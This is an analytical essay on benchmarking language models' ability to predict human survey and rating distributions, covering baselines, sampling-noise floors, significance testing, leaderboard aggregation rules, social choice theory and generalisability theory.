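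That makes GPT-4's result a little more impressive, but the standard is still low. On the book questions, people did worse than a uniform guess in all four comparisons, with errors from 0.236 to 0.281. Democrats made up 73% of the participants for OpinionQA and 69% for the books, and Meister and colleagues describe an hourly payment with no reward for accuracy. They point out that people are known to misjudge the other party's views, and that nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about what others think. Comparing a model with experienced pollsters who had time to look up old surveys would better test whether it could replace existing expertise.

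### The SimBench score

Hu and colleagues build the uniform baseline into the score itself. The idea is to measure how much of the uniform guess's error a model removes:

$$S(P,Q) = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P,Q)}{\text{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and $U$ is the uniform distribution. A uniform guess scores 0, rather than the majority answer, because a uniform guess contains no information about people.

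The formula breaks down when people's answers are close to even. If they split 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the uniform error is 0.01, and a model with a respectable error of 0.05 would score −400. If the split were exactly even, the evaluator would have to divide by 0. So for each question, Hu and colleagues divide the model's error by the average uniform error over the whole dataset $D$:

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P_i,Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}\text{TV}(P_j,U_j)}\right)$$

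Take an invented dataset with two questions, whose average uniform error is 0.30, and a model with an error of 0.20 on both:

| People's answers (%) | Uniform error | Model's error | Score from the first formula | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 33 |
| 65, 15, 10, 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50 | 33 |

The model and a uniform guess both score 33 on the first question, but the uniform guess scores −33 on the second. A score of 0 therefore indicates performance equal to a uniform guess only when averaged over the dataset. The denominator differs between datasets, so the same error lowers the score more on some than on others, which can affect the ranking once the results are averaged.

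The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Hu and colleagues reasonably interpret Claude's score as removing about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human answers. They also write that its predictions are still closer to uniform than to the human answers, which doesn't follow, because the score doesn't distinguish a model that is too cautious from one that is too confident. If 60% of people say "yes" to a yes-or-no question, predictions of 54% and 66% both have an error of 0.06 and score 40 under the first formula. The 54% prediction is closer to an even split than to the human answers, but the 66% prediction is 16 points from an even split and only 6 from the human answers.

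### The error of a perfect model

A model that predicted exactly how all Democrats would rate a book would still have an error above 0, because the reference comes from only about 18 of them. The noise floor is the average error of such a model.

It follows from the usual formula for sampling error. If a share $p$ of the whole group would choose an option, the share in a random sample of $n$ people varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Unless the sample is very small, this variation is roughly normal, and the average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Adding the options together and halving the sum, as total variation requires, gives

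$$E[\text{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{2p_i(1-p_i)}{\pi n}}$$

The shares of different options are related, since someone who picks one can't pick another, but this doesn't affect the result, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. For options that are equally popular, the formula gives:

| People in the group | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
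| 18 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Halving the sampling noise takes four times as many respondents. The noise is smaller when most respondents choose the same answer. Unequal survey weights increase it because they make some respondents count for much more than others.

The books have four possible ratings and about 18 raters per group, so the floor would be 0.16 if the ratings were equally popular. They aren't quite, so a better estimate starts from the discretisation error that Meister and colleagues report for 30 random draws, which is 0.115 on the books. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so the error for 18 draws would be 0.115 × √(30/18), or 0.148.

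On the books, a uniform guess scores 0.223, a perfect model would score about 0.15, and Opus scored 0.207. Opus removed only 7% of the uniform guess's error, but even a perfect model would remove only about a third. Opus therefore achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement, which is still a weak result.

Subtracting 0.15 from a model's score doesn't give its true error, because the model's mistakes and the sampling noise partly cancel. Suppose a group is evenly split between two options and 18 of its members answer. A model that predicts 50% has an expected error of 0.09. A model that predicts 60% is off by 10 points, but its expected error is only about 0.13. Noise therefore makes models look more alike than they are. Adding more books makes each average more precise and can help show which model is ahead, but recovering the true size of the gap requires more raters per book.

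The noise also complicates comparisons between datasets. With 300 or more people in a group and four options, the noise floor is at most 0.04, so nearly all of Opus's best error on OpinionQA, 0.146, comes from the model. On the book dataset, a perfect model would have had about the same error as Opus had on OpinionQA, so some of the apparent difficulty of predicting people's taste in books comes from having too few raters.

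Hu and colleagues set minimum group sizes for this reason. All five surveys in their grouped split have a minimum of 300 people per group. The uniform error in that split is 0.362, so with groups of 300 a perfect model would score roughly 90 on questions with four options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw error of 0.183 is well above the error a perfect model would have. But two datasets in the population split, DICES and NumberGame, have a minimum of only 10. If the actual groups are close to that small, a perfect model would lose many points on them.

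An evaluator who has the individual answers can estimate the noise without the formula by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and measuring the distance between the halves' answer distributions. Both halves are noisy, and each is half the size of the full sample, so on average this distance is about twice the full sample's noise floor. For the books, two groups of nine raters would differ by about 0.30.

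*CogGym* uses split halves to judge how well models predict people's average responses. It covers 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. The researchers gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment, they computed $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the model's average responses and people's. One half of the participants predicted the other half with an $R^2$ of 0.93 on experiments with text, 0.95 with images and 0.92 with video. The best models reached 0.59, 0.58 and 0.43 respectively.

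So noise in the human data explains little of the models' shortfall in these experiments. The researchers also repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants. This is a stricter check than splitting the original sample because it shows whether the result holds for people recruited at another time.

A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If a model's average responses moved up and down with people's but only half as far, the $R^2$ would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the model reversed the pattern, since squaring the correlation removes its minus sign. *CogGym* therefore compares whole distributions using Wasserstein distance for continuous scales and Jensen–Shannon divergence for categories, both of which range from 0 to 1. Its human split-half figures can't serve as a ceiling for these distances because the figures measure agreement on averages. The equivalent test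 would be to compute the same distances between two halves of the participants.

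## Averaging many conditions into one ranking

Claude 3 Opus's error of 0.207 on the book ratings covers only one condition, while a leaderboard combines all the conditions into one number. On the leaderboard that Meister and colleagues published, Opus comes first with an average error of 0.226 and GPT-4 second with 0.229, both for stated percentages. Under most conditions the two models differ by much more than 0.003, so their order depends on how much weight each condition gets in the average.

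### The leaderboard in parts

Meister and colleagues also give the error for each dataset and steering method, so readers can rebuild the leaderboard. Each score for stated percentages is the unweighted mean of six errors, one for each combination of three datasets and two steering methods. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other three models. The last two columns below show each error divided by the error of a uniform guess on that dataset, which is 0.381 on OpinionQA, 0.223 on the books and 0.486 on GlobalOpinionQA.

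| Condition | Opus | GPT-4 | Opus, % of uniform error | GPT-4, % of uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, label | 0.238 | 0.181 | 62 | 48 |
| OpinionQA, label and examples | 0.146 | 0.179 | 38 | 47 |
| Books, label | 0.285 | 0.248 | 128 | 111 |
| Books, label and examples | 0.207 | 0.208 | 93 | 93 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, label | 0.275 | 0.319 | 57 | 66 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, label and examples | 0.208 | 0.237 | 43 | 49 |
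| Mean | 0.2265 | 0.2287 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

Opus's lead is about 0.002 when calculated to one more decimal place. Much larger differences cancel out in the average. GPT-4 is ahead by 0.057 on OpinionQA with a label, and Opus is ahead by 0.044 on GlobalOpinionQA with a label.

Giving the six errors equal weight is a choice that makes individual items count unequally. There are 235 books but only 100 questions in each of the other datasets, so one question about politics counts more than twice as much as one book.

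### A lead within the margin of error

Meister and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±0.006 for each model. If the two errors were independent, the margin for the difference between the models would be $\sqrt{0.006^2 + 0.006^2}$, or about 0.008. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.01 for Opus to a lead of 0.006 for GPT-4.

But the errors aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing such models question by question. Suppose one model has errors of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 on three questions, and another has 0.07, 0.22 and 0.37. The averages are 0.20 and 0.22, and each is very uncertain because the questions vary so much in difficulty. Yet the first model's error is 0.02 lower on every question. Comparing only the averages misses this consistency. A paired comparison captures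 it by using the difference on each question, which removes the variation in difficulty.

The standard error of a paired difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$ are the standard errors of the two models' averages and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors across questions. A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, so the same formula works for margins. If both models find the same questions hard, $\rho$ is positive and the margin shrinks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) states the same condition for the gain from pairing.

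Pairing probably wouldn't make Opus's overall lead of 0.002 statistically significant. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the margin of error from 0.008 to 0.006, and the lead would be significant only with a correlation above 0.9. Miller's example with invented models uses correlations from 0.37 to 0.64. Pairing could matter on GlobalOpinionQA with examples, where Opus leads by 0.029 and the unpaired margin is 0.030. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce that margin to about 0.022, which would make the lead significant. Checking this requires both models' errors on each question, since the correlation can't be calculated from the averages.

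The published intervals may also be slightly too narrow. Combining the intervals of the six conditions as if they were independent gives 0.006, which matches the leaderboard. But the two steering methods use the same questions, so a question that is hard with a label is probably also hard with examples. If the errors under the two methods were perfectly correlated, the interval would be 0.008.

Related groups of questions cause the same problem in other tests. Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

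These intervals describe how much the average might change with other questions of the same kinds, but not with other datasets. The difference between Opus and GPT-4 varies across conditions by far more than these margins, so a fourth dataset could easily put either model ahead. Adding questions to the existing three datasets would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Other rules for the same numbers

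Other ways of combining the twelve errors would also be reasonable. Meister and colleagues published the scores in the first two rows below, and the rest are calculated from their tables.

| Rule | Opus | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.226 | 0.229 | Opus |
| Mean error without GlobalOpinionQA | 0.219 | 0.204 | GPT-4 |
| Mean error, each question counting equally | 0.233 | 0.228 | GPT-4 |
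| Geometric mean of the errors | 0.221 | 0.224 | Opus |
| Mean share of the uniform error removed (%) | 29.9 | 31.1 | GPT-4 |
| Conditions won | 4 | 2 | Opus |
| Highest error | 0.285 | 0.319 | Opus |
| Highest error as % of the uniform error | 128 | 111 | GPT-4 |

The second row omits GlobalOpinionQA because it comes from the comparison with human participants, who didn't do that dataset. Without it, GPT-4 is clearly ahead, by 0.015, with intervals of 0.003 and 0.004. If the other two datasets have equal weight, Opus leads only when GlobalOpinionQA has more than 29% of the total weight, and a plain mean gives it 33%.

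Dividing each error by the dataset's uniform baseline changes the leader because it changes the weights. An error difference of 0.01 becomes 4.5 points on the books but only 2.1 on GlobalOpinionQA. The books, where GPT-4 does better with a label, get almost half the total weight.

A raw average treats an improvement of 0.05 as equally valuable on every dataset, even though it removes a much larger share of the uniform error on the books than on GlobalOpinionQA. Dividing each dataset's error by its uniform error corrects for this, but it gives the most weight to the books, which measure models least well because their reference data, with only about 18 raters per group, is the noisiest.

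The order of averaging and dividing also matters. If an evaluator averages the errors first and then divides by the average baseline of 0.363, Opus leads by 37.7 to 37.1. This order keeps the ranking of the raw averages, because both are divided by the same number. Dividing before averaging changes how much each condition counts, so a paper that reports a "normalised" score needs to state which order it used.

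GPT-4's 1.2-point lead under the normalised rule is also within the margin of error, which is about 2 points when the published intervals are combined, before allowing for uncertainty in the baselines. The result shows that two reasonable rules can rank nearly tied models differently, and it is not evidence that GPT-4 is the better model overall.

Opus's win looks most convincing when conditions are counted, at four to two, but one of those four wins is by 0.001, on the books with examples. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that rules based only on order treat a lead of 0.0001 the same as a lead of 1,000. If the books with examples count as a tie, the score is three to two. Opus's lead on GlobalOpinionQA with examples is within the unpaired margin, so if that condition is also treated as undecided, each model has two wins.

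The geometric mean multiplies the six errors and takes the sixth root. Dividing a dataset's errors by its baseline can't change the ranking, because it changes every model's product by the same factor. The geometric mean is therefore useful when datasets differ in difficulty. But it gives great weight to very low errors, which helps Opus because of its 0.146 on OpinionQA. A user who wants to avoid bad failures may prefer to rank models by their highest error, but the leader then again depends on whether the evaluator divides by the baseline.

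*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the plain mean as following "unspoken utilitarian principles". A large gain on one task can offset losses on several others, just as a utilitarian may accept harm to some people for a greater benefit to others. This is reasonable if a user will do all the tasks about equally often, but few users of simulated respondents will divide their work evenly between American politics, taste in novels and the values of 19 countries.

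The ranking also depends on how the steering methods are weighted. When prompts give only a label, GPT-4 has a lower average error than Opus (0.249 against 0.266). When they also include examples of past answers, Opus has the lower error (0.187 against 0.208). The leaderboard gives prompts without past answers 50% of the weight, but on these figures GPT-4 would be the better choice for someone who used such prompts more than 56% of the time.

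### Benchmarks as elections

Researchers have studied this problem with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, from ordinal benchmarks, which combine only the rankings on each task.

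Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, limits what ordinal benchmarks can do. With at least three models and two tasks, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- It always produces a complete and consistent order.
- If every task ranks model A above model B, so does the result.
- No single task decides the result whatever the others show.
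- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this affects a real benchmark. They use HELM MMLU, which tests 23 models on 57 academic subjects and records several measures, including accuracy, response time and answer length. Here the measures are the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of those three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever of these models an evaluator ranks first, another beats it on two measures. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

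Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2 to a ranking of 15 models on world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model had changed. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Opus down one place on speed. Additions like this reversed the order of existing models in 44 subjects.

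The same thing could happen with distributional alignment. If an evaluator ranks the five models on stated percentages under each of the six conditions, Opus's ranks add up to 12 and GPT-4's to 12.5, so Opus leads. If a sixth model fell between them on OpinionQA and on the books with only a label, and did worse than both under the other four conditions, Opus would drop one place under each of the first two. Its total would rise to 14, while GPT-4's would stay at 12.5. GPT-4 would then lead because of the addition of a model that does worse than it under every condition.

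Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, so it doesn't rule out good rankings in practice. Gordienko and colleagues show that comparing models in pairs gives a consistent order when the rankings have certain patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they report. Pairwise comparison also produces no cycle among the five models on Meister and colleagues' leaderboard, and on stated percentages it ranks them in the same order as the mean.

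The theorem doesn't apply to a mean of errors, because the mean uses the size of each lead, and adding another model doesn't change the existing averages. However, the result depends on the scale of each task, as the uniform baselines showed.

Zhang and Hardt's main result is that, in both kinds of benchmark, the more the tasks differ in how they rank models, the more the overall ranking shifts after a change that shouldn't matter. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for measuring this trade-off, gives adding weak models as an example. The research group Social Foundations of Computation, which maintains the package, reports the trade-off in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks.

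GPT-4 has a lower error than Claude 3 Haiku under all six conditions, so no set of weights can put Haiku ahead on average error. Opus and GPT-4 each have the lower error under some conditions, so their order depends on the weights. Benchmark designers usually add varied tasks to make a score more general, but if those tasks rank the models differently, the overall order depends more on the weights. Dividing by a baseline reflects a different view of which errors matter. A ranking that depends on such a view needs an argument for it, which the usual plain mean doesn't provide.

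### The weights inside SimBench

SimBench's weights are harder to see. Hu and colleagues average the score over test cases, and their cap of 500 cases per dataset in the population split is meant to stop large datasets from dominating. But the grouped split adds 6,343 cases from only five surveys, which already supply 2,500 of the 7,167 in the population split. The published averages of the raw errors fit a calculation in which every case counts equally, whichever split it belongs to. On that basis, the weights are:

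| Source | Cases in both splits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey | 2,143 | 15.9% |
| Afrobarometer | 2,031 | 15.0% |
| Latinobarómetro | 1,745 | 12.9% |
| OpinionQA | 1,484 | 11.0% |
| International Social Survey Programme | 1,440 | 10.7% |
| The other 15 datasets | 4,667 | 34.5% |

About two thirds of the score therefore comes from five opinion surveys, even though the benchmark's 20 datasets cover a wide range of questions. The European Social Survey alone counts 143 times as much as the smallest dataset, a set of 15 moral dilemmas.

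These weights probably make the models look better than equal weights would. Hu and colleagues found that models do best on ordinary survey questions. They do very badly, often worse than a uniform guess, on Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and ratings of jokes. The three datasets on those subjects supply 281 cases, about 2% of the total.

The weights also hide some unusual strengths. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, which Hu and colleagues single out as exceptionally high. The questionnaire has only 22 cases, so that result adds just 0.1 points to GPT-4.1's overall score. If the 20 datasets in the population split counted equally, it would add 3.1 points to that split's score.

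Equal weights would create another problem, because small datasets would make the total less stable. If the 15 moral dilemmas vary as much as SimBench's cases do overall, their average has a standard error of about 14 points, and it would get a twentieth of the weight. Grouping similar datasets first, such as all opinion surveys, would limit both problems, although someone would still have to decide which datasets are similar.

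### Ties on SimBench

GPT-4.1 scores 34.55 on SimBench and DeepSeek-R1 scores 34.52, with standard errors of 0.48 and 0.43. The gap of 0.03 points is far smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 1.3 points. Hu and colleagues find no significant difference between the two models, so they share third place. Their tests also find no significant differences among the models in sixth, seventh and eighth place, whose scores range from 28.99 to 27.77.

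Those tests treat the two models' results as independent samples, although all models were evaluated on the same cases. Comparing results case by case would probably help most with o4-mini, which ranks both sixth and eighth because Hu and colleagues ran it with high and low reasoning effort. The two runs differ by 1.22 points, less than the unpaired margin of 1.43. Both runs are likely to score poorly on the same questions, and if their scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing them would reduce the margin to about 1.0. The small benefit from extra reasoning could then be statistically significant.

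Clustering, by contrast, may make Hu and colleagues' standard errors too small. The grouped split pairs each question with several groups, such as different age bands, so its 6,343 cases contain far fewer independent questions, and they describe no adjustment for this. Resampling whole questions, while keeping the two models' results on each one together, would fix both problems.

One of the reported significance tests also looks wrong. The results show o4-mini with low effort as significantly better than the model ranked immediately below it (p < 0.001). In the full ranking, that model is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores 27.61, only 0.16 points lower. With standard errors of about half a point, that gap is too small to be so significant. Hu and colleagues may have tested o4-mini against a model further down.

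### Models and results that are missing

A leaderboard can also mislead by leaving entries out. Meister and colleagues' leaderboard has 16 entries because it lists each model once per estimator. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B have four entries each, but the Claude models have two each, since Anthropic's interface didn't provide token probabilities.

These gaps do no harm as long as readers compare entries for the same estimator, but averaging whatever is available for each model would badly distort the ranking. Opus would have a mean error of 0.276 over stated percentages and written sequences. GPT-4 would have about 0.33, because its average would also include token probabilities, with errors of 0.550 before temperature scaling and 0.273 after it. Opus would rank higher only because nobody could run it on token probabilities, the hardest test. Over the two estimators that both models have,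 GPT-4 leads with 0.254 to Opus's 0.276.

Smaller models are missing because they often failed to produce the required output. Llama 2 13B followed the instructions for stated percentages 83% of the time but wrote a valid sequence only 11% of the time. Meister and colleagues left it out, along with five other models. This kept the comparison complete for the remaining five, but it also removed Llama 2 70B, which nearly always succeeded with percentages and could have been ranked on them.

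The leaderboard leaves out models that fail to follow the format, so it measures accuracy only among the rest. Someone choosing a small model to run on their own computer learns nothing about its accuracy from such a ranking, and the top five models may give too favourable a picture of language models in general. SimBench does include small models, because Hu and colleagues retried failed outputs, and several of these models score below a uniform guess.

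An evaluator could also keep the failures and score each one as a uniform guess. This would rank every model and penalize unreliable output, but it would mix the ability to follow instructions with knowledge of people. Failures would even improve the score of a model whose valid predictions are worse than a uniform guess, as all five models' predictions were on the books with only a label. Publishing the success rate next to the error on valid answers avoids this mixing and lets users decide how much failed answers should count.

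## How much the order of models changes between conditions

Meister and colleagues tested five models, which form ten pairs. When the models state percentages, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku keep the same order under all six conditions, with GPT-4 always having the lower error. In each of the other nine pairs, the model with the lower error under one condition has the higher error under another.

### Five models under six conditions

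The table gives each model's error for stated percentages, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | OpinionQA, label | OpinionQA, examples | Books, label | Books, examples | GlobalOpinionQA, label | GlobalOpinionQA, examples | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.238 (4) | 0.146 (1) | 0.285 (4) | 0.207 (1) | 0.275 (1) | 0.208 (1) | 0.226 |
| GPT-4 | 0.181 (1) | 0.179 (2) | 0.248 (2) | 0.208 (2=) | 0.319 (2) | 0.237 (3) | 0.229 |
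| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 (3) | 0.211 (4) | 0.257 (3) | 0.208 (2=) | 0.327 (3) | 0.234 (2) | 0.244 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.222 (2) | 0.200 (3) | 0.297 (5) | 0.221 (4) | 0.333 (4) | 0.252 (4) | 0.254 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.292 (5) | 0.280 (5) | 0.239 (1) | 0.226 (5) | 0.397 (5) | 0.314 (5) | 0.291 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.363 |

The top two models, GPT-4 and Opus, have nearly the same mean but very different ranks across conditions. GPT-4 never ranks below third. Opus ranks first under four conditions and fourth under the other two, both of which give the model only a label. GPT-4 therefore leads on average when the prompt contains only a label, while Opus leads when it also contains examples.

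Some of the reversals are smaller than the margin of error. Llama 3 70B beats GPT-4 on GlobalOpinionQA with examples by 0.003, when the margin of error is about 0.03. But in five of the ten pairs, each model beats the other by more than the margin of error under at least one condition. These pairs are Opus with GPT-4, Opus with Llama, and GPT-3.5 with each of Opus, Llama and Haiku.

GPT-3.5 ranks last under five conditions and first under the sixth, the books with a label. Its lead over GPT-4 there is 0.009, just within the margin of error, but it is clearly ahead of the other three models. This is probably not because GPT-3.5 knows more about readers. Its error on the books stays between 0.215 and 0.239 whether it gets no label, a label or examples, and whether it states percentages or writes out 30 answers. A uniform guess has an error of 0.223, so GPT-3.5 may be spreading its answers fairly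 evenly whatever the book. The errors alone can't confirm this, because two quite different distributions can be equally far from the human one. Measuring how far GPT-3.5's answers are from uniform would show whether this explanation is right.

### What the average hides about the books

On the leaderboard, the five models' mean errors run from 0.226 to 0.291, which is 20% to 38% below the uniform guess's 0.363. On the books, however, every model does worse than a uniform guess when the prompt gives a label. When the prompt gives examples, the errors of Opus, GPT-4 and Llama are about 7% below the uniform guess's, Haiku's is 1% below, and GPT-3.5's is 1% above. If the two kinds of prompt count equally, all five models, including the one at the top of the leaderboard, do worse on the books than a guess that gives each rating 25%.

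The average looks good because the models do so well on the other two datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, the uniform guess has an error of 0.486, which leaves far more error to remove. Opus lowers that error by 0.211 with a label and by 0.278 with examples, which outweighs its loss of 0.062 on the books with a label.

Which model comes first also depends on which datasets are included. Without GlobalOpinionQA, which the comparison with people also leaves out, GPT-4 leads by 0.015. Opus leads by 0.012 without the books and by 0.009 without OpinionQA. Llama is third, Haiku fourth and GPT-3.5 last whichever dataset is left out.

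### Splitting the variation into three parts

The grid contains 30 errors, from 0.146 to 0.397. An analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, can show how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from the conditions. It writes the error $e_{mc}$ of model $m$ under condition $c$ as

$$e_{mc} = \mu + a_m + b_c + r_{mc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all 30 errors, 0.249. The model effect $a_m$ is the difference between the model's own mean and $\mu$, and the condition effect $b_c$ is the same for the condition. The interaction $r_{mc}$ is whatever remains. For Opus on OpinionQA with examples, the calculation is

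$$0.146 = 0.249 - 0.022 - 0.046 - 0.035$$

Opus's error is usually 0.022 lower than average, and errors under this condition are 0.046 lower than average. Combining these two differences gives an expected error of 0.181 for Opus here. Its actual error is 0.035 lower than that, so Opus does unusually well under this condition, even for a good model on an easy test.

Squaring each part's effects and adding up the squares over the grid gives that part's share of the variation. The shares below are calculated from the published tables.

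| Errors included | Conditions | Models | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages, five models | 61% | 19% | 19% |
| Stated percentages, without GPT-3.5 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| Sequences of 30 answers, five models | 39% | 8% | 53% |

The condition share is the largest for stated percentages. It doesn't affect the order of the models, because a hard condition raises every model's error by the same amount, but it makes errors from different studies hard to compare. For example, an error of 0.25 would be higher than the errors of four of the five models on OpinionQA with examples, but lower than those of all five on GlobalOpinionQA with a label. Slightly more than half of the condition share comes from the choice of dataset, and most of the rest comes from whether the prompt contains examples.

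The model share is the part a leaderboard shows. GPT-3.5 accounts for about two thirds of it because its mean is far from the others. Without GPT-3.5, the model share falls to 6%, and the interaction is nearly twice as large. The grid is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 is usually worse than the other four models, but much weaker evidence about how to rank those four.

The interaction between model and condition produces rank reversals. Without it, the gap between any two models would be the same under every condition, so the same one would always rank higher. For stated percentages, about three quarters of the interaction arises because some models do relatively better on particular datasets, and only a tenth because some models gain more from examples across all the datasets. The largest single contribution, 29%, comes from GPT-3.5's result on the books with a label.

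The interaction also contains noise. With other questions of the same kind, each of the 30 errors would have been slightly different, and some of these differences would look like a model's special strength or weakness. The published confidence intervals imply that this noise makes up only about 7% of the interaction, and probably less, since all the models answered the same questions. The intervals don't cover the effects of wording, because Meister and colleagues asked each question in only one way. If one model responds badly to a particular prompt, that also counts as interaction, and the grid gives no way to tell it apart from a lasting weakness.

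The order of the models is much less stable when they write out 30 answers. With both kinds of prompt, Opus has the lowest error on GlobalOpinionQA and the highest on the books. With a label, its error on the books is 0.483, more than twice GPT-3.5's 0.226. Interaction accounts for over half of the variation, and differences between the models' means account for only 8%.

### Generalisability theory

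Psychologists and educational researchers call this kind of analysis generalisability theory. It grew out of work by Lee Cronbach and colleagues in the 1960s. In an essay exam, for example, a student's mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as the student's ability, and the exam board wants to know whether the ranking of students would stay the same with different topics and markers. The theory treats the topics and markers used as a sample from a larger set that the board would have accepted. It then estimates how far the results apply to the rest of that set.

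For a leaderboard, the models take the place of the students and the conditions take the place of the topics. The main summary is the generalisability coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/n}$$

The two variances measure how much models really differ and how much each model's standing shifts between conditions, and $n$ is the number of conditions in the average. $G$ is roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages on two samples of $n$ conditions. It is 1 if the models' relative standing never changes and 0 if the averages don't help predict results in new conditions. Averaging over more conditions raises $G$ because a model's unusually good and bad results tend to cancel out.

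The variances are adjusted for the small number of models and conditions, so they differ from the shares in the table. For stated percentages, the standard deviation is about 0.024 between models and 0.029 for the interaction. A model's standing therefore shifts between conditions by slightly more than models typically differ from each other. $G$ rises from 0.41 with one condition to 0.80 with six, a level many researchers would consider acceptable for ranking people.

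That figure is too high because the six conditions come from only three datasets. A model that does badly on the books with a label may well do badly on them with examples too, so the two results aren't independent samples of its ability. Averaging the two kinds of prompt and treating the datasets as the sample gives a $G$ of 0.64, or 0.54 without GPT-3.5. By the same calculation, reaching 0.80 with all five models would take about seven datasets. When the models write out sequences, the estimate of the real differences between them is below zero even with all six conditions, which researchers conventionally report as a $G$ of 0. The averages then don't help predict how the models would rank on a new dataset.

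All of these coefficients are very rough, because five models and three datasets are a tiny sample by the theory's standards. Calculating them also means treating the datasets as roughly a random sample of the tasks a user cares about, but Meister and colleagues chose theirs deliberately, two on politics and values and one on books. A pollster who asks only political questions could reasonably ignore the books dataset, and would then find a more stable order of models.

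The theory also distinguishes ranking models from judging whether a model is good enough. Ranking requires only that the differences between models hold on new datasets. Predicting a model's error on a new dataset also requires knowing how hard that dataset is, so the formula must add the condition variance to the interaction variance. This lowers the coefficient for six conditions from 0.80 to 0.55. A leaderboard is therefore more reliable for choosing which model to try than for predicting how accurate it will be.

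### SimBench's two splits

SimBench has far more datasets, and its order of models is more stable. Hu and colleagues report each model's average total variation distance on the population split, which compares the model with everyone in a dataset, and on the grouped split, which compares it with one demographic group.

| Model | Population split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.197 (1) | 0.183 (1) |
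| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extra reasoning | 0.201 (2) | 0.189 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.211 (3) | 0.212 (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.212 (4) | 0.206 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.215 (5) | 0.218 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.229 (6) | 0.246 (9) |
| o4-mini, low effort | 0.234 (7) | 0.226 (8) |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.235 (8) | 0.214 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 0.237 (9) | 0.225 (7) |
| Uniform guess | 0.335 | 0.362 |

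The same nine entries lead on both splits, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is first on each. In an analysis of variance of these nine entries, differences between models account for 87% of the variation, and the interaction between model and split accounts for only 10%. But each split averages over many questions and at least five datasets, which cancels out much of the difference in how the models rank from one dataset to another. The agreement between the splits therefore doesn't mean the models would rank the same way on every dataset.

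Even so, some models change rank between the two splits. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is 0.006 ahead of o4-mini with high effort on the population split and 0.032 behind it on the grouped split. The standard errors of the overall scores suggest a margin of roughly 0.007 for a difference within one split, so only the first gap could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is 19th on the population split and 10th on the grouped split.

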